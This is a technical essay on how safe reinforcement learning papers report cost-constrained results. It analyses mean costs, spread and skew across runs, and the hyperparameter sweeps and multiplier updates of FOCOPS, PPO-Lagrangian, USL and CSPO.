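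Researchers often treat closeness to the limit as a success. *CUP* (2022) praises methods whose cost curves almost coincide with the limit, and says that staying below it usually results in a poor return. That makes sense when each extra unit of cost allows more return. But then marking every mean above the limit as a violation penalizes about half of the methods that work as intended.

If a method's expected cost were exactly the limit of 25, averaging over 1,000 runs instead of ten would bring its mean cost much closer to 25, but the mean would still be above the limit half the time. If three methods all had this expected cost, all three would count as violations in one comparison out of eight, and the table would show no winner, as it does for Goal.

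A small difference in expected cost changes the chance of a red mark only slightly. With Hopper's SE of about 2, a method with an expected cost of 24 would still have a 31% chance of a red mark, while one with an expected cost of 20 would have a chance below 1%.

On the velocity tasks, mean cost is below the limit more often than above it. With the two automatic updates, it exceeds the limit in three of eight cases when the limit is 25 and in one of eight when the limit is 400. The multiplier can only lower cost, so once λ reaches zero, a run that hasn't learned to move fast enough to reach the limit stays below it. This is probably why most costs are below the limit at 400.

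Comparing the mean cost with the limit still works for identifying large failures. In *CUP*, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 54.91 on a swimming task with a limit of 24.52, and noise couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large.

One remedy is to allow a tolerance. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018), which reviews benchmarks in a neighbouring field, says that a test environment should define reasonable error margins for satisfying constraints. With a tolerance of 5%, a cost of up to 26.25 would pass at a limit of 25, so both Goal results above would pass. A method on Hopper with an expected cost of exactly 25 and an SE of 2 would fail 27% of the time instead of 50%. A tolerance helps little unless it is large compared with the SE, and it must apply only to the evaluation. If researchers also raised the training limit to 26.25,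 a method whose expected cost matched that limit would again fail 50% of the time.

### How the winner depends on the limit

On Ant with a cost limit of 25, the basic update has the highest return, 3,387, but its mean cost of 27.75 is marked red for exceeding the limit, so PID wins with a return of 3,332. The interval for the basic update's cost runs from 24.2 to 31.3, which includes the limit, so the evidence for excluding it is weak. Excluding PID on Walker2d matters less, because PID exceeds the limit by almost 5 and its return is only 5 points higher than the winner's.

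Some changes of winner between the two limits mean little. On Hopper, the basic update wins at 25 and PID wins at 400, but PID's lead at 400 is 31 points with an SE of about 67. The basic update's return hardly changes, from 1,682.52 at a cost of 24.54 to 1,682.93 at a cost of 357.75, so the agents incurred about 333 more units of cost for almost no extra return. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 25, PID's lead over the fixed λ is more convincing, at 103 points with an SE of 35.

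A mean cost well below the limit isn't necessarily a success either. The fixed λ on Circle had a cost of only 4.75 ± 3.93 at a limit of 25, which would have met the limit of 10 on average. The frontier is steep at such low costs, so using more of the allowance would probably have raised return a lot. Red marks show overshoots as small as half a unit, but there is no mark for an undershoot of 20.

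### When the SD is larger than the mean

On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the winner is the fixed λ, with a cost of 283.79 ± 427.59. If the costs were normally distributed with these values, a quarter of the runs would have a negative cost, which is impossible.

Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, recommend a check for such cases. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two SDs of the mean. If that range extends below zero for a quantity that can't be negative, the data must be skewed. In one of their examples, insulin concentrations of 296 ± 172 imply a range from −48 to 640. For the HalfCheetah costs, the range is −571 to 1,139. Half of the 24 costs in the velocity table fail this check. Hopper's 24.54 ± 6.23 passes, with a range from 12 to 37, so the estimate of 47% is at least reasonable.

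As an invented example of a skewed result, suppose ten runs have costs of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45, 880, 910 and 925. Their mean is 284 and their SD is 429, almost the same as the published values. Seven runs hardly ever break the speed limit and three break it most of the time, so no run has a cost near the mean.

The published figures nearly require such a split. Suppose that each step costs at most 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so that no run can average more than 1,000. With a mean of 283.79, the SD could be at most about 410 if only two of the ten runs exceeded the limit of 400, and at most about 415 if four did. The reported SD of 427.59 is possible only if exactly three runs exceeded the limit.

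Without that bound on cost, the mean and SD would not determine the share of failing runs. A normal distribution would put 39% of runs above 400. For skewed data, Limpert and Stahel prefer the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. A log-normal distribution fitted with their conversion formulas would put about 20% of runs above 400. But a log-normal distribution has one peak and no zeros, so it wouldn't describe the invented runs well either.

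The returns may be split in the same way. Suppose the seven slow runs each return 2,860 and the three fast ones 6,950. The mean is then 4,087 and the SD 1,976, close to the published 4,088.51 ± 1,972.41. These returns are invented, but 2,860 is almost exactly the mean return of the fixed λ at a cost limit of 25, where the runs kept to the speed limit. In this scenario, the seven slow runs lower the mean cost enough for the method to qualify, and the three fast runs, which break the constraint, raise its mean return enough to win. The slow runs are the only ones a designer could use, and they return less than the mean returns of the two methods ranked below.

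A few bad runs can also pull the mean return down. On Ant with a cost limit of 25, the fixed λ meets the limit with a mean cost of 0.52, but its return is −2,602 ± 6,697, so at least some of its agents are useless.

### How much stricter the training limit would have to be

Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a cost limit stricter than the required one, so that more runs meet the requirement. They don't test this, but we can use their standard deviations to estimate roughly how much stricter the limit would need to be.

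In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below the mean plus 1.28 SDs. If 90% of runs are to have a cost below 25, the training limit should therefore be

25 − 1.28 × SD

This assumes that the mean cost equals the training limit, that the distribution is normal, and that the SD stays the same when the limit changes.

| Result at a limit of 25 | SD | Training limit for 90% of runs to comply |
|---|---|---|
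| Goal, more consistent method | 0.56 | 24.3 |
| Goal, less consistent method | 1.82 | 22.7 |
| Ant, basic update | 4.96 | 18.6 |
| Walker2d, basic update | 5.61 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, basic update | 6.23 | 17.0 |
| Walker2d, PID update | 12.71 | 8.7 |
| Hopper, PID update | 15.69 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah, PID update | 28.28 | −11.2 |

The value in the last row is impossible because cost can't be negative. The HalfCheetah result fails the check for skew, so the formula shouldn't be used there. Hopper's PID result also fails this check, and its 4.9 is little more than a sign that the method is unreliable.

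For the basic update on Hopper, the training limit would be about a third lower. This would reduce the return, because the frontier is steep there. Linear interpolation between the basic update's result and the fixed λ's result at a cost of 6.31 puts the reduction at about a tenth, but this is only a guess because the fixed λ's returns vary so much.

Assuming a constant SD is probably too pessimistic. The basic update's SD on Hopper is 6.23 at a limit of 25 and 35.00 at 400, and the SD also rises with the limit on the other three velocity tasks. If the SD shrank in proportion to the mean, a training limit of 18.9 would be enough. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals, which account for this. With ten runs, 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs comply requires a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.28. With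 an SD of 6.23, the ten runs would need a mean cost of 10.3 or less.

A stricter limit also has to actually lower the cost. *AutoCost* (2023) tested limits below zero in a setting where any cost was unacceptable. At −1.0, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, while PPO-Lagrangian behaved about the same as at a limit of zero. A negative limit changes little for PPO-Lagrangian because λ already can't fall at a limit of zero, since cost is never negative. Tightening a positive limit can change whether λ rises or falls. For example, a run with a cost of 20 lowers λ at a training limit of 25 but raises it at a limit of 17.

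There is also some direct evidence that positive limits matter. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit for existing methods from 0 to 15, the agents on the easier tasks became less safe, in line with the new limit, but did not earn substantially more reward. Lowering a limit on such tasks might therefore reduce reward only slightly. This won't work everywhere, though, since a tighter limit only increased the violation on the simulated driving task.

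### Reporting the runs themselves

With ten runs, a paper could print all ten costs and returns, in an appendix if the main table has no room. Readers could then compute any mean, SD or share they wanted, and they would easily see a split like the one on HalfCheetah.

The most useful addition to the main table would be the share of runs that are feasible, meaning their average cost is within the limit. This share answers the engineer's question without assuming how costs are distributed, but it is still an estimate. If seven of ten runs comply, a 95% interval for the true share extends from about 35% to 93%. Even if all ten comply, the interval extends down to about 69%.

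Return is harder to summarise. The mean over all runs includes return that a method earned by breaking the constraint. The mean over feasible runs excludes that return but creates a selection problem. Suppose method A has ten feasible runs with an average return of 20, and method B has two feasible runs with an average return of 24 and eight that exceed the limit. B has the higher average among feasible runs, but only because eight of its runs are left out, while all ten of A's are counted. An engineer using B would have to train five agents, on average, to get one that complies.

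The table should include both means and the number of feasible runs. *GNBG-C* (2026), a benchmark for constrained optimisation, is a good example. It averages solution quality only over runs that found a feasible solution and reports the number of those runs. It also reports the percentage of all 450 runs that reach a given quality, counting runs without a feasible solution as failures. A safe reinforcement learning paper could likewise report the share of runs that stay within the cost limit and reach a given return. In the invented HalfCheetah example, 70% of runs would meet both conditions if the required return were 2,500, and none would if it were 3,000. Researchers should choose these thresholds before they see the results, so that they can't pick ones that favour their method.

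Wagner and colleagues use a related measure for episodes, the safe reward, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. Every episode stays in the average, so a violation raises the score when the episode's return is negative. On the Goal task with the Point robot, for example, CPO has an average return of −1.5 but a safe reward of −1.3, because zeros replace some negative returns.

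*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an example of fuller reporting on single episodes. It trains ten seeds, evaluates each for 1,000 episodes, and reports the share of safe episodes overall, the share for the worst seed, and the largest violation in any episode. Before those 1,000 episodes, it uses ten others to choose which saved version of each agent to evaluate. An engineer who trains several agents and keeps the one with the lowest measured cost should likewise evaluate it on new episodes, because that low cost may be partly due to luck.

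Summary statistics that resist outliers can hide runs with very high costs. The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If nine runs cost 10 and one costs 900, the ordinary mean is 99 and the interquartile mean is 10. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that dropping such runs hides an algorithm's shortcomings. It describes an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on one task, so ten runs had a 60% chance of containing no failure. A researcher would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

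## FOCOPS: a sweep in which cost stays level and reward changes

Averaging over tasks can hide failures, just as averaging over runs can. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS and reports its return and cost on every task at every setting of the sweep, so readers can check each average against the per-task results. The results are old, but the method is still a common reference point. OmniSafe includes it, and *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer method, sets out the FOCOPS equations in an appendix.

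### A temperature, a multiplier and a cap

FOCOPS updates its policy in two steps. It first works out the ideal next policy without asking whether a neural network could represent it:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp((A − ν × A_C) / λ)

Here A is the action's advantage, meaning how much more return it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The notation is easy to misread because FOCOPS uses ν, not λ, for the Lagrange multiplier, and λ is a temperature that controls how far the policy moves in one update. In the second step, gradient descent moves the network towards the ideal policy.

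Suppose two actions are equally likely and their values of A − ν × A_C are +0.5 and −0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the ideal policy chooses the better action 88% of the time. It does so 66% of the time at 1.5 and 55% at 5. A high temperature therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The temperature stays fixed throughout a run. The multiplier, ν, follows the basic update but is capped at ν_max to limit the penalty. Zhang and colleagues start ν at 0 and update it with a learning rate of 0.01.

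The hyperparameter δ also limits the size of each step. The algorithm skips states in which the policy has already moved by more than δ, and ends the update early once the average movement exceeds δ. A NeurIPS reviewer of *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) pointed out that δ seems to work like an adaptive temperature and could mask the effect of λ. In the example above, a temperature of 0.1 would raise the better action's probability to 99.995% in one update, but δ would probably stop the update long before that. The sweep varies λ and ν_max but not δ, so it shows how much the temperature matters only with this limit in place.

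### Why a cost of 0.50 is the limit

The sweep uses six simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost of each step is the robot's speed, whereas in the velocity tasks of Spoor and colleagues, a robot incurs cost only when it goes too fast. For Ant and Humanoid, which move on a plane, speed in any direction counts.

Zhang and colleagues set each task's cost limit at 50% of the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps of training. In the sweep tables, they divide every return and cost by the unconstrained agent's. A normalised cost of 0.50 is therefore nominally the limit, and a normalised return of 0.80 is 80% of the unconstrained agent's return.

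Normalising puts the tasks on a common scale. In original units, the cost limits range from 20.14 on Humanoid to 151.99 on HalfCheetah, so a plain average of costs would mostly reflect HalfCheetah. But a constrained agent can earn a higher return than the unconstrained PPO agent. On Hopper, FOCOPS reaches a normalised return of 1.06 at about half PPO's speed, which means PPO had not found a very good policy in a million steps. If PPO does badly on a task, every method's normalised return is higher there.

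Another reviewer asked why the limit was 50% and whether FOCOPS would also do well at other limits. The sweep used only one limit per task, so it can't show how FOCOPS performs at others.

### Ten temperatures

The table shows the averages over all six tasks, and the separate results for the two tasks on which return varies most.

| Temperature λ | Average return | Average cost | Walker2d return | Walker2d cost | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost |
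|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
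| 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 5.0 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The highest temperature is fifty times the lowest, yet average cost stays at 0.50 or 0.51, while average return ranges from 0.53 to 0.73. On Walker2d, return at the lowest temperature is half the return at 1.5, with almost the same cost.

The multiplier ν explains this pattern because it pushes cost back towards the limit whatever the temperature is. With 2,048 steps per update, a run of a million steps adjusts ν about 490 times. No comparable mechanism corrects the return, so an agent with a poor temperature has the same speed allowance as the others but earns less return from it, for instance by weaving sideways on Humanoid, which adds as much to the cost as moving forwards.

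So the level costs are good evidence that the multiplier works across this range of temperatures, but not that the temperature is unimportant. PPO-Lagrangian, which has the same kind of multiplier, also keeps its average cost level, between 0.49 and 0.51, in its own sweep over ν_max.

The best temperature also differs by task. It is 1.0 on HalfCheetah, 2.0 on Hopper, 2.5 on Humanoid and 4.0 on Swimmer. Choosing the best one for each task would raise the average return from 0.73 to 0.77, although part of that gain would come from picking the highest of ten noisy results.

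### What "7.4% worse" refers to

Zhang and colleagues describe FOCOPS as largely insensitive to both hyperparameters. They report that other temperatures perform 7.4% worse on average than the best one, 1.5, and that removing the cap lowers performance by 0.3% compared with ν_max = 2.

Both percentages describe return. The average normalised return is 0.728 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.675 across the other nine temperatures, which is 7.4% less. The calculation leaves out cost, so readers need the cost columns to tell whether the agents broke the speed limit.

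Even as a summary of return, the 7.4% figure depends on which temperatures are in the sweep. Five of the nine alternatives lie between 1.0 and 3.0 and come within about 3% of the return at 1.5, the supposed optimum; one of them, 2.0, does slightly better. The other four are 8% to 27% worse. The method would have looked less sensitive with more values between 1 and 3 in the sweep, and more sensitive with more extreme ones.

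The first version of *First Order Optimization in Policy Space for Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) put the worst-case loss at 2.3%, relative to an optimal temperature of 1.3, but its own table contradicts this. Average return fell from 0.687 at 1.3 to 0.504 at 2.5, a loss of 27%, and at 0.5 it was 0.705, higher than at the stated optimum.

The 0.3% is probably left over from that version, where removing the cap lowered average return from 0.687 to 0.685. The rounded returns in the final version give a loss of about 1%, which is still small.

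### A cap that does nothing

The first version reports results to three decimals, and on Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, return and cost are identical at multiplier caps of 3, 5, 10 and infinity. Training is too noisy for four separate experiments to agree this closely. Almost certainly, the multiplier never reached 3 on these tasks, so the same seeds produced the same runs at all four settings.

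A cap set above the highest value that ν reaches has no effect, so any method would be insensitive to it. Only the rows in which the cap limits ν are informative. With ν_max = 1 in the final version, FOCOPS has a cost of 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer, both more than a fifth over the nominal limit. These two tasks evidently need a larger penalty than a multiplier of 1 can supply.

This row also has the highest average return in the table, 0.74, so ranking by return alone would select the only cap that clearly breaks the constraint. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing the best setting among those that approximately met the limit. Their sweep supports a narrower and more useful claim than insensitivity: on these six tasks, a cap of 2 or more works, and a cap of 1 is too low for two of them.

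### Two errors that cancel

The paper includes the same sweep over ν_max for two baselines, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Neither baseline's average cost looks especially sensitive to the cap. TRPO-Lagrangian's average stays between 0.52 and 0.55, but two of the tasks behave very differently.

| ν_max | Average cost | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
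| 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Between the first row and the last, HalfCheetah's cost falls by 0.17 and Swimmer's rises by 0.17. The other four tasks hardly change, so the average is 0.55 in both rows. Swimmer's cost rises from 6% above the limit at ν_max = 2 to 56% above it with no cap, while the average changes by only 0.03.

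The average cost over tasks is a poor check on constraints, because staying well under the limit on one task doesn't make up for exceeding it on another. The highest cost on any single task is more informative. For TRPO-Lagrangian it is 0.68, 0.53, 0.67, 0.67, 0.77 and 0.78, in the order of the table, so only ν_max = 2 comes close to the limit on every task.

The rise in cost on Swimmer is strange, because a higher cap allows a larger penalty, which should lower cost if it has any effect. The multiplier may have been oscillating, but we can't tell from the averages at the end of training.

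PPO-Lagrangian's average return falls from 0.66 at ν_max = 1 to 0.55 without a cap. The largest single drop is on Humanoid, where return falls from 0.73 to 0.55 when the cap goes from 10 to infinity. Removing a cap of 2 lowers average return by about 9% for PPO-Lagrangian and about 1% for FOCOPS. This comparison favours FOCOPS, though it concerns only return.

PPO-Lagrangian looked much more sensitive to ν_max in the first version of the paper, which described it as "extremely sensitive". With ν_max = 1, its return on Ant was negative, which the table shows as zero. The same entry is 0.80 in the final version. Presumably the implementation or the training changed, which made the baseline fairly robust. A sweep tests only one implementation of a baseline, and the implementation can affect the results more than the hyperparameter does.

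### Ant's cost of 0.55

In the final version's main table, FOCOPS's mean cost on Ant is below the limit. In the sweep tables, it is 0.54 or 0.55 in all sixteen rows, about a tenth above the limit. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Ant is also between 0.53 and 0.55 in five of its six rows, which weakens the explanation that FOCOPS breaks the limit there whatever its settings. The two methods have similar costs on other tasks too, often 0.47 on HalfCheetah and usually about 0.52 on Humanoid. The HalfCheetah figure is hard to take at face value, because if the agent were really under the limit, its multiplier would fall and it would speed up.

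More likely, the denominator changed. If Zhang and colleagues normalised these runs with a new unconstrained agent whose cost on Ant was 9% lower than that of the agent used to set the limit, the limit would be 0.55 on the new scale. The exceptions fit this explanation too. PPO-Lagrangian's one low cost on Ant, 0.49 at ν_max = 2, and the return from the same setting both match the first version's main table. The whole ν_max = 2 row for TRPO-Lagrangian matches that table to within 0.01. The final sweep therefore seems to combine old and new runs.

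Differences of a few hundredths from 0.50 may come from the scale, though this is a guess. Changes within one task's column are therefore more reliable evidence than the column's distance from 0.50. The shift from 0.53 to 0.78 on Swimmer is too large for the scale to explain.

### From the interval to the spread

The sweep tables have no ± figures. The main tables do, and according to their captions these are normal 95% bootstrap confidence intervals over ten seeds. To estimate how uncertain a mean is, a bootstrap program draws ten results at random from the ten runs, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 averages estimates the standard error of the mean, and the number after the ± is 1.96 times that estimate.

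Working backwards gives the approximate SD across runs. In the first version's main table, FOCOPS has a return of 0.727 ± 0.136 on Walker2d:

- SE = 0.136 / 1.96 = 0.069
- SD ≈ 0.069 × √10 = 0.22

With only ten runs, the bootstrap slightly underestimates the SE. Correcting for this raises the SD across single runs to about 0.23, almost a third of the mean.

The same conversion matters for cost. On Swimmer, FOCOPS has a cost of 0.495 ± 0.035, which implies an SD of about 0.06. The mean is within the limit, but a single run with a cost of 0.55 would be nothing unusual. (The share of runs within the limit would show this directly, and the paper doesn't give it.)

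These intervals also give a rough idea of the noise in the sweep. If the sweep used ten runs per setting with a similar spread, the average return over six tasks would have an interval of about ±0.03, and the difference between two averages would have an interval of about ±0.04. Temperatures from 1.0 to 3.0, with average returns of 0.70 to 0.73, would be indistinguishable. The averages of 0.53, 0.63 and 0.64 at the extremes would be clearly lower, while the 0.67 at a temperature of 4.0 would be only just distinguishable.

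The noise may be larger than this. The first version appears to include the same setting, λ = 1.3 with ν_max = 2, in both of its sweeps, but Humanoid's return is 0.954 in one and 0.843 in the other. That gap of 0.11 is larger than expected from the main table's interval of ±0.048, and no hyperparameter seems to have changed. A reviewer also found it unclear what the random seed affected in the sweep.

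### Testing the best run again

An appendix to the paper reports a test that is still uncommon. For each method and task, Zhang and colleagues picked from the ten trained agents the one with the highest return among those within the cost limit at the end of training. They then ran that agent for ten episodes on each of ten new seeds. An engineer who trained ten agents in order to deploy one would do something similar.

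In the final version, FOCOPS has the highest return on five of the six tasks. Its costs are less reassuring.

| Task | Limit | FOCOPS cost on new seeds | Difference from limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 105.21 | +2% |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 158.39 | +4% |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 81.26 | −2% |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 21.58 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 17.23 | −30% |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 73.35 | −10% |

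All six agents were within the limit when Zhang and colleagues chose them, but three exceeded it on the new seeds, none by much. The whole 95% interval lies above the limit only on Humanoid, so the other two excesses could be due to chance.

The ± in this test has the same name as in the main tables but measures something else. Each entry comes from a single trained agent, so its interval measures how much that agent's results vary between test seeds. The interval can be narrow even if the method's results vary widely between training runs.

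Choosing the best run also changes the returns. In the first version, CPO's average return on Hopper was 0.576 over ten runs, while its selected agent earned 1.246 on the new seeds. On Walker2d, FOCOPS averaged 0.727 and its selected agent earned 1.135. These higher figures are fair estimates for someone who trains ten agents and keeps the best, but they are far too optimistic for someone who trains only one.

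Selection probably also explains some of the excess cost. These tasks reward speed, so the agent with the highest return among those that pass is likely to be close to the cost limit. Some such agents pass only because their measured cost happened to be low. The measurement is also slightly out of date, since the last 100 training episodes can span nearly 50 policy updates.

The other methods had the same problem. The first version reports this test for 24 selected agents, one for each of four methods on each of six tasks. On the new seeds, 11 of the 24 had a mean cost above 0.50, including two of FOCOPS's six. CPO's agent on HalfCheetah had the highest mean cost, at 0.647, followed by PPO-Lagrangian's on Swimmer, at 0.618.

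## New methods swept beside a Lagrangian baseline: USL and CSPO

FOCOPS still relies on a Lagrange multiplier. Other researchers see the multiplier as the problem and argue that a method that replaces or supports it needs less tuning. To show this, they sweep one hyperparameter of the new method and one of a Lagrangian baseline, then compare the results. Such a comparison can be unfair in ways that a sweep of one method can't.

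*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) introduced USL (Unrolling Safety Layer), which replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty factor κ. USL is now mainly of historical interest. *CSPO* (ICML 2026) keeps the multiplier and adds a correction to it.

### Why every large enough κ can give the same answer

Suppose a robot earns a return of 6x − x² at speed x, where x must be between 0 and 1. Without the upper limit, its best speed is 3. With the limit, its best speed is 1, where extra speed would still add return at a rate of 6 − 2 = 4 per unit. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit.

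A fixed multiplier gives the objective 6x − x² − λ(x − 1), and a penalty factor gives 6x − x² − κ × max(0, x − 1). These objectives differ only below the limit, where the multiplier still rewards the robot for slowing down and the penalty factor has no effect.

| Coefficient | Best speed with fixed λ | Best speed with penalty factor κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
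| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The multiplier has to be exactly 4, whereas any κ of 4 or more works. With such a κ, the penalty for going above the limit is larger than the reward from the extra speed. Below the limit, the robot gains by speeding up, so the best speed is at the corner where the penalty begins. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. A squared penalty, (κ/2) × max(0, x − 1)², has no corner, so no finite κ brings the best speed down to 1. The best speed is 1.5 at κ = 6 and 1.04 at κ = 100.

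In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) give a general theorem for P3O, a penalty method built on PPO. If the penalty weight κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions. However, their proof assumes that the constrained solution is also the best point of the Lagrangian, which isn't true of every problem. In the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues, with sin x limited to 0.5, the multiplier is 0.58, but κ has to be at least 1.73, three times the theorem's threshold. At κ = 1, the penalised solution still breaks the limit.

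Setting κ to a million would exceed any such threshold but make learning harder. P3O estimates a new policy's cost from states the old policy visited, and κ multiplies the error in that estimate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ measures how far the policy has moved. Raising κ from 5 to 20 therefore requires a δ one sixteenth as large to keep the same error bound.

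A large κ also makes gradient steps uneven. Suppose the robot is at a speed of 1.01 and follows the slope with a step size of 0.01. With κ = 5, the next step takes it to 1.00. With κ = 100, the next step takes it to 0.05, and the robot needs about 20 more steps to climb back to the limit. The best speed is the same for both values, but a learner with κ = 100 spends most of its time far below that speed.

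### The sweeps in SafeRL-Kit

USL aims for no unsafe steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the expected future cost from every state, discounted by 1% per step, must be at most 0.1. If an unsafe step is certain to happen, it must be at least about 230 steps away to satisfy this constraint.

The method has two stages. The first trains the policy with the exact penalty at κ = 5. The second adjusts each action before the robot carries it out, in up to 20 small steps that lower its predicted cost.

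Zhang and colleagues compare USL with two Lagrangian methods in SafeRL-Kit, their software library. One uses a single multiplier, and the other, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), uses a neural network to give each state its own, so that dangerous states can carry a heavier penalty. In both, the multiplier's default learning rate is 0.00001, one thirtieth of the policy's.

| Method | Hyperparameter | Task | Reported effect |
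|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | Multiplier learning rate | SpeedLimit, with a race car | λ oscillates, and higher rates can sharply reduce performance |
| FAC | Learning rate of the multiplier network | MetaDrive, a driving simulator | The same, but stronger |
| USL | Penalty factor κ | SpeedLimit and MetaDrive | Cost may not settle if κ is too small; curves are almost identical once κ is large |

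Based on these sweeps, they recommend a multiplier learning rate far below the policy's and a κ above 5, with a grid search over κ for better performance. Recommending a grid search does not fit well with the idea that κ needs little tuning. The results are shown as learning curves, with no final numbers in the text.

It is also unclear how much of this evidence concerns USL. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, describes the same sweeps in nearly the same words for a method called EPO, which is essentially USL without its second stage. The appendix of the later USL paper still uses the race car for SpeedLimit, although the paper's main results for that task come from a four-legged robot.

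The second stage can hide the effect of κ. On the four-legged robot's task, the share of unsafe steps was 0.63% with both stages, 5.05% with the penalty alone and 38.87% with the second stage alone. Using the second stage alone amounts to setting κ to zero, so the penalty clearly matters somewhere between 0 and 5. At κ = 5, the second stage removes most of the remaining violations. A sweep of κ with this stage on is therefore weak evidence of how well the penalty would work by itself. The cap on policy movement in FOCOPS may similarly hide the effect of its temperature.

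FAC also performs well at its default learning rate. On the same task, it had a return of 979 ± 12 with 1.07 ± 0.58% unsafe steps, compared with 966 ± 5 and 0.63 ± 0.55% for USL (the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over five seeds). Even if FAC is much more sensitive than USL, a user who keeps its multiplier learning rate low gets similar results.

### From a distance to a larger multiplier

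CSPO addresses a delay in the basic multiplier update, which needs many updates to build up a strong penalty. Let g be the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and let ∇g be the gradient of g with respect to the network's weights. A small change Δ in the weights changes the cost by about ∇g · Δ. The smallest change that brings the cost back to the limit is the solution of:

minimise ½‖Δ‖² subject to g + ∇g · Δ = 0

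The shortest route goes straight against the gradient, so Δ = −t∇g for some number t. Substituting this into the constraint gives g − t‖∇g‖² = 0, so t = g/‖∇g‖² and:

Δ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

The length of this step, g/‖∇g‖, is the estimated distance to the constraint boundary. If the cost is 10 over the limit, the estimated distance is 0.5 when the gradient has length 20 and 5 when it has length 2. For the same violation, the step is therefore shorter where the cost changes more steeply.

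Cost estimates are noisy, so *CSPO* aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation. It adds the following penalty to the objective, with w = 1/‖∇g‖²:

(α/2) × w × max(0, g)²

During a violation, with w held constant, the gradient of this penalty is αwg∇g, which is α times the step above with its sign reversed. Gradient descent subtracts it and so moves towards the boundary. The Lagrangian already contributes λ∇g, and adding the two gives an effective multiplier:

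λ_eff = λ + α × max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

With λ = 0.5, α = 0.3 and a violation of 10, the effective multiplier is 1.25 when the gradient has length 2 and 0.5075 when it has length 20. The added term is zero once the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. Like the proportional term of a PID update, it responds to the current violation, while λ still accumulates past ones. CSPO needs both, because a squared penalty alone would leave some violation, as in the speed example.

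In practice, it is safer to think of α as the strength of the correction. It doesn't equal the share of the violation that an update removes, because the optimiser multiplies the gradient by a learning rate of 0.0003 and the implementation clips w and smooths it over time.

### Four starting values and four learning rates

An appendix to *CSPO* compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian on a selection of navigation and locomotion tasks, using four starting values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1 and four multiplier learning rates. The text doesn't state the four learning rates or the number of seeds, and the results are again plotted as curves without a table.

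CSPO's final return and cost are similar for starting values between 0.001 and 0.05. At 0.1, it is cautious early in training, ends with a lower return and keeps its cost below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian is reportedly more sensitive to the starting value, with high values making it too cautious and low values causing long violations of the limit or oscillation. The multiplier learning rate mostly affects CSPO's behaviour during training rather than its final results, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost swings more widely.

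The range of starting values for λ is narrow in practice. Even the highest, 0.1, gives cost little weight, and Spoor and colleagues started λ at ten times that value. With the default learning rate of 0.035, the Adam optimiser could move λ across the whole range in about three of a run's 500 updates, so it would be surprising if the starting value still mattered at the end. Early caution might have a lasting effect on a policy, but chance differences between runs seem at least as likely to explain the results.

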